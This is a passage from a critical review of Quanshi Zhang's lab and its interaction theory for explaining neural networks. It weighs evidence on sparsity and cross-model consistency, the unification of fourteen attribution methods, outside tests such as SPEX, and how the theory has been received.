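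The lab's 2025 paper on first principles is subtitled "interactions explain the learning dynamics", but "describe" would be safer than "explain" on this evidence. The number of phases may not be settled either, since another 2025 preprint from the lab has "three-phase dynamics" in its title.

### Language models

By 2026 much of the lab's work concerned large language models. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of open models the same passages of financial or general text. For each passage, they chose a next word that both models ranked highly and used ten meaningful words from the passage as variables. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient and had the same sign in both models.

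Each prediction involved between 2 and 22 shared interactions and between 58 and 78 unshared ones. Even so, Lou and colleagues report similarities of 61% to 77% among the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, and lower similarities for older models such as BERT. The percentages are high because the measure compares net effects, in which positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose the shared interactions add up to 3, and 60 unshared ones, each worth plus or minus 0.25, add up to 1. The similarity is then 75%, although the unshared effects add up to 15 if their signs are ignored.

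Lou and colleagues argue that effects that cancel like this behave like noise. These effects do make little difference on the complete prompt, but only some of them take effect on a masked prompt, so they may not cancel there. This matters because the claim that interactions explain a network depends on masked prompts.

The paper also finds that shared interactions tend to be small and unshared ones large. Measurement error could produce the same pattern. Noise distorts large interactions most, as Zhang and colleagues warn in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, so large interactions would look different in two models even if the models agreed. It's unclear how much noise remains after the lab's corrections, and the same doubt applies to the finding that small interactions generalise better. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*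 (2026) uses the same extraction method to study how models react to changes in wording.

Lou and colleagues acknowledge that they explain one predicted word at a time, not a whole chain of reasoning, and that cost kept them from testing larger or closed models. Their largest models have around 14 billion parameters, which is small for 2026.

### Tests from outside the lab

All the experiments above come from Zhang's lab and its collaborators, or use its method. The best outside evidence for sparsity comes from a team at the University of California, Berkeley. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that finds important interactions among about 1,000 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a later paper on the same approach, reports that an earlier general framework was limited to about 20 inputs.

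Kang had already worked on the Sparse Möbius Transform, which, according to the SPEX paper, fails in practice because Harsanyi dividends amplify noise. SPEX instead uses a Fourier transform, which describes the output by whether an odd or even number of inputs in a group is masked. Small errors in the output stay small in this form. The algorithm chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy channels, so it needs only tens of thousands of runs for 1,000 inputs.

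SPEX also assumes sparsity, but Kang and colleagues tested how well its short lists of interactions predicted the model's output on 10,000 random masks per input. The predictions would have been poor if many more interactions had mattered. The tests used film reviews and two question-answering datasets, with a small BERT-type model and the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. On long inputs, SPEX reproduced the outputs up to 20% better than methods that give each part of the input a single score. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

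This supports the claim that a few interactions, mostly small ones, dominate the output, and it does so on much longer inputs than the lab can handle. It gives less support to the idea that AND and OR are the natural units. An AND among five inputs becomes 32 terms in the Fourier version, so a model that needs only a few terms in one form may need many in the other. Kang and colleagues don't claim that their terms are the model's own patterns of inference, and they note that SPEX can fail when the interactions aren't sparse.

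### Symbolic structure inside a network

In the same month as the lab's August 2026 paper, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) reached a similar-sounding conclusion about a different subject in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They study whether the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a network uses to represent its input internally encode items paired with positions, such as "cats" as subject and "dogs" as object.

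To find out, the researchers trained a simple formula to imitate a network's internal vectors from such pairs, then fed the imitation into the rest of the network and checked whether the answer was still right. In ten small networks that reverse lists of letters, the best version of the formula preserved the correct output at least 99.98% of the time. A version that ignored position did very badly. The approach also worked on seven large language models. When the researchers edited a vector to move "clever" from the subject of a sentence to its object, the model behaved as if it had been given the altered sentence.

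Unlike universal matching, this test can fail, because the formula is too restricted to fit every network. Several plausible ways of assigning positions did give poor results. The test also directly checks what the network's internal vectors represent. Zhang and colleagues overwrite internal features too when they mask image blocks at an early layer, but only to hide part of the input. The researchers who ran this test must supply the positions themselves, and they don't claim to know how the network produces its vectors. Their results make it more plausible that networks contain some kind of symbolic structure, but the researchers didn't test whether AND-OR interactions are part of it.

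## The case against common explanation methods, and how it was received

Zhang thinks the field of explainable AI (XAI) has produced many explanations but little science, and he offers interactions as a remedy. He made this complaint in tutorial slides for the IJCAI conference, *Efforts in Pushing XAI Towards Science* (2020), when the theory of interactions was still new. His collaborators have since repeated parts of it. Some of the objections are much stronger than others, so they are easier to judge separately.

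### What Zhang objects to

Zhang's broadest objection is that the methods rest on intuition. He calls many of them "heuristic technologies, rather than science" and says they have very few theoretical foundations. That fairly describes how the methods began. One researcher guesses that a pixel matters if a small change to it changes the output a lot, another that hiding a pixel will reveal its importance, and each builds a method on that guess. But methods that began this way can still be sound, and several of them later passed tests that Zhang's own group devised.

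Zhang also points out that the methods conflict with each other. One of his slides shows six methods producing different heat maps of the same image. He adds that each method is consistent only with itself, so one can't be used to check another. This disagreement counts against the methods only if they measure the same thing. A map of how the output would change if each pixel were removed and a map of how to split credit among the pixels can both be right even if they differ.

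There is no independent way to settle such disputes. Zhang says the field lacks convincing ways to evaluate an explanation. Huiqi Deng, who was a postdoctoral researcher in Shanghai, goes further in *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation* (2025), arguing that there is no ground truth for explanations and that popular methods may give the same heat map for "cat" as for "dog".

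Interactions have the same problem. 段's lecture slides describe how Zhang's lab tested an early method for finding words that work together. No dataset records which words a network really combines, so the researchers made up their own formulas, such as

$$y=x_1+x_2x_3+x_4x_5+x_6+x_7$$

The correct groups are known in advance here, because only multiplied variables interact. This is a sensible test of the algorithm, but it can't show that a language model combines words in the same way.

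An explanation can also be shown to fail without any ground truth to compare it with. Zhang's slides cite the 2018 paper *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* for the point that many heat maps look like the output of edge detection. A map that mostly traces outlines already visible in the photograph reveals little about what the network learned.

The objection closest to Zhang's own programme is that explanations don't connect what a network knows with how well it performs. He divides the field into semantic explanations, which identify the concepts a network uses, and mathematical ones, which analyse its capabilities. He argues that semantic explanations rarely help anyone improve a network, and that mathematical ones rely on assumptions, such as that the network is very shallow or infinitely wide, and can't explain where meaning comes from. He compares the problem to that of engineers whose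 car has run safely for a year, but who still want to know how often it will crash and how to make it safer with no accident to study.

Deng makes the same complaint about debugging. Some researchers have tried to use explanations to improve networks, for example on the assumption that smoother explanations make a network more robust, but Deng says this approach lacks theoretical and experimental support.

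Zhang replies to the theorists that a mathematical proof "is not equivalent to 'understanding.'" The warning is good, and it applies equally to his own matching theorem, which holds for any table of numbers.

### Fourteen methods in one formula

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023), on which Zhang is the corresponding author, provides the best technical support for the criticisms. It rewrites fourteen attribution methods, up from seven in an earlier version, as different ways to divide the same effects.

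The starting point is the Taylor expansion around the baseline that the sparsity proof also uses, a sum of terms built from the output's slopes and higher derivatives there. As before, the terms for a group *S* add up to its interaction, *I*(*S*). Terms that contain only variable *j* add up to its independent effect, ψ(*j*). The score that a method gives to variable *i* then takes the form

$$a_i=\sum_j w_{i,j}\,\psi(j)+\sum_{|S|>1}w_{i,S}\,I(S)$$

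Each weight *w* is the fraction of an effect that the method credits to *i*. According to Deng and colleagues, the methods differ essentially in these weights.

Their example is a network that recognises whether a room is a study. A book adds 3 points to the score, and the interaction between a book, desk and lamp adds another 2, so a room with all three scores 5. The Shapley value gives each object a third of the interaction's 2 points. Occlusion-1, which hides one variable at a time and records how far the output falls, gives each object all 2 points.

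| Method | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 5 |
| Occlusion-1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Occlusion-1 counts the interaction among the three objects three times, because hiding any one of them destroys it. It would count an interaction among ten patches of sky ten times.

Deng and colleagues then propose three principles for a faithful method. It should leave almost none of the output unexplained, credit each effect only to the variables that produce it, and divide each effect into shares that add up to exactly that effect. (The paper's introduction words the principles slightly differently and omits the first.) Eight of the fourteen methods break at least one principle.

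| Principle | Methods that break it, according to Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Little left unexplained | Gradient×Input, Grad-CAM, LRP-ε |
| No credit to uninvolved variables | Occlusion-patch, LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor |
| Shares add up to the effect | Occlusion-1, Occlusion-patch, Prediction Difference |

Occlusion-patch, for instance, hides a block of pixels and attributes the whole change in output to each pixel in the block, including effects due only to neighbouring pixels. The six methods that pass are the Shapley value, DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients and two versions of DeepLIFT.

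This work is useful because it replaces a vague complaint about heuristics with specific faults and shows that some methods that seem different are the same. For example, LRP-ε passes credit backwards through a network layer by layer, while Gradient×Input multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input, but they give the same scores in networks with the common ReLU activation.

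However, the unification does not fully cover all fourteen methods. For five of the methods that work backwards through the layers, the theorems cover only the step from one layer to the one before. A method can share credit correctly at every step and still give the wrong result for the whole network. For example, the paper's summary lists the same formula for DeepSHAP and the Shapley value, but DeepSHAP gave clear errors in the HarsanyiNet tests.

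At least one verdict also looks doubtful. Deng and colleagues fault Gradient×Input for ignoring interactions but accept that its shares add up. But the method takes the slope at the input, not at the baseline. In the study-room formula, the slope for the book is 3 + 2 = 5 when the desk and lamp are present, and the slopes for the desk and lamp are 2 each. Gradient×Input therefore gives the same scores as Occlusion-1 and also counts the interaction three times. The published verdict makes sense only if the expansion is around the input, as it was in the paper's earlier version.

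The experiments provide limited evidence for the formulas. Deng and colleagues compared their formulas with the actual scores of seven methods, using polynomials and a small network trained on handwritten digits. The average error was at most 0.16% for the polynomials and 2.69% for the network. But the researchers kept only the first two orders of the expansion, and their baseline was the input with random noise added. If the noise was small, two orders would describe almost any smooth function well. For Gradient×Input, the error was zero because the derived formula repeats the method's definition.

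### Who has to accept the principles

The second and third principles follow naturally if an attribution is meant to divide up the output, but someone who wants a different kind of answer has no reason to accept them. The bank's loan applicant, for example, may want to know whether the application would have succeeded without the existing debt. Occlusion-1 shows this, as long as the baseline value stands for no debt. The scores for debt, income and employment won't add up to the output, but this question doesn't require them to. A Shapley value for debt would be less useful, because it averages over many imaginary applicants with other details missing.

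The principles also don't end the disagreement among methods, because the six that pass can still give different scores. Deng and colleagues consider an interaction of the form

$$x_1^2\,x_2\,x_3^2$$

Integrated Gradients divides the effect among the three variables in proportion to their powers, giving them 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. The Shapley value gives each a third. Under both methods, the shares add up to the whole effect and no uninvolved variable receives a share. The paper suggests that the Shapley value may suit photographs better, since Integrated Gradients tends to favour bright pixels, but this is a judgement about the task and doesn't follow from the principles.

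The three principles don't determine the baseline either. In his 2020 tutorial, Zhang had already listed two unsolved problems with the Shapley value: how to choose the baseline values and how to divide an input into players. A method can obey all three principles and still give a misleading answer if a researcher makes either choice badly.

Deng and colleagues concede most of this. They say a method that satisfies their principles isn't necessarily ideal, and that the right method depends on the task. They also checked the principles against two older measures. Methods that satisfied all three principles usually predicted more accurately how the output would respond to changes in the input, and were "a bit better on average" at locating the main object in a photograph. This support is modest, and the researchers caution that neither measure guarantees a faithful explanation.

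The paper appeared in a journal as *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2024). According to its abstract, the field still had no universally accepted criterion for preferring one method to another. The principles are best seen as a candidate criterion, persuasive to readers who already think of the output as a sum of interactions but much less so to others.

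### Another call for foundations

Other researchers share Zhang's concern for foundations. In *Position*, a paper for the ICML conference, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to prioritize basic questions over developing more explanation methods. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. It classified 77% as proposing a new method, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation was supposed to achieve. A manual check of 25 of its answers agreed with 88% of them, so the figures are approximate, but such errors are too few to explain the gap.

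They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About 71% had used attribution methods, and these respondents named 16 different techniques. About 44% of all respondents didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. All this closely fits Zhang's diagnosis and seems to have been reached independently, because the paper cites none of his work.

Zhang looks for foundations in the mathematics of the network, whereas Moshkovitz and colleagues start from the person who will use the explanation. In their view, researchers should specify the user and the task, then test whether the explanation helps, because a doctor, a regulator and an engineer need different things. They write that foundations are not limited to proving theorems about existing methods, which is largely what the fourteen-method paper does. They also warn against measures that are mathematically precise but useless in practice.

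Interactions would do well on part of the checklist that accompanies the paper, because they are defined exactly and experiments could disprove claims about their sparsity or transfer between networks. Experiments can't disprove the matching theorem, and the checklist includes "axiomatic claims with no evidence" among the faults to avoid. The lab's theory is weakest on practical use. Its tests of sparsity and transfer compare interactions with network outputs, but don't measure how well interactions help an engineer find a bug or a doctor spot a wrong diagnosis.

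Zhang could fairly reply that the checklist isn't meant for him. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt work that studies the insides of models mainly for scientific understanding. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, adds that a good paper need not meet every criterion, though authors should consider removing claims that are hard to falsify. But the exemption doesn't cover the group's practical claims. Zhang faults other methods for not improving networks, and Deng recommends interactions for debugging, so usefulness is a fair test of their own approach too.

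The survey also gives some support to the methods that Zhang criticises. About 44% of respondents said that explanation methods had helped significantly, and another 32% said moderately, even though only 29% had chosen a method for its rigorous research backing. These answers don't prove that the methods work, because people who find explanations useful may be more likely to answer such a survey, and earlier research found that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. Still, the results make it harder to dismiss a method just because nobody has derived it from first principles.

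### Reception among Chinese researchers

Zhang had a reputation on Zhihu before the interaction theory existed. At the start of 2020, an image-processing engineer who couldn't trace the faults in a model's output decided to survey the research on interpretability. The resulting list of 161 papers, apparently written for Zhihu, survives on the programming site CSDN as *pytorch 模型同一轮两次预测结果不一样_2020年的最新深度学习模型可解释性综述[附带代码]* (2020). (The second half of the title means "a survey of the latest deep-learning interpretability in 2020, with code".) The engineer began with the homepages of two 大佬 (leading figures), Zhang and Zhou Bolei.

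*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* has 154 citations on the list, the most of any CVPR 2018 paper there. So Zhang's standing came from work on image networks, and the list isn't evidence for the theory that came later.

The clearest sign that anyone outside Zhang's lab adopted the theory is a lecture 段 gave in January 2024 to an information security laboratory at Beijing Institute of Technology. The laboratory had already held sessions on common explanation methods, legal texts and graph networks. 段 divides the field into the same semantic and mathematical halves as Zhang's 2020 tutorial and lists almost the same faults under each. 段 also presents interactions as theoretical infrastructure for the whole field, and says that they replace biased empirical methods with unbiased estimates. That last claim goes too far, because an estimate is biased if it tends to miss the correct value,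 and without ground truth nobody knows the correct value of an explanation.

段 also accepts some evidence that Zhang's criticisms ought to rule out. In one experiment described in the lecture, the language model BERT tended to treat a whole clause or noun phrase as a unit, and to separate units at commas and words like "and". 段 notes with approval that this matches human grammar. But the critics of heat maps don't accept agreement with human intuition as proof, and the method allowed only groups of consecutive words, which already favours phrases. One student's lecture does at least show that the theory has been taught elsewhere, but not how many people in the room were convinced or whether any went on to use it.

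Deng, who gave a talk on the theory in 2025, is now an assistant professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, so the theory has spread to a second institution. But Deng helped to build the theory and still presents the results as those of "our group". Deng begins the talk cautiously, saying that interactions address the problems of reliability and debugging "to some extent", and ends by saying that they can enable debugging and optimization. In between, Deng links poor generalization and adversarial attacks to complex interactions. Those findings may help to diagnose a network, but Deng gives no example of an engineer using them to repair one.

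The promotional note from the journal that published Zhou and colleagues warrants similar caution. It credits the researchers with an "interaction theory system" that provides solutions to the complex learning dynamics of networks, but the paper describes the search for first principles as unfinished.

Independent criticism is harder to find. Ordinary web searches turn up no named Chinese critic of the interaction theory and no published answer from Zhang to one. They also miss the comments under the Zhihu posts, where Chinese readers would be most likely to object. Another likely place to find objections is the public reviews at ICLR, where the lab published its 2024 sparsity proof. Until someone has read both, the lack of visible opposition is no reason to think that Chinese researchers agree with Zhang. A lecture, a reading list and a former colleague's talk are also far too little evidence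 to establish what those researchers think.
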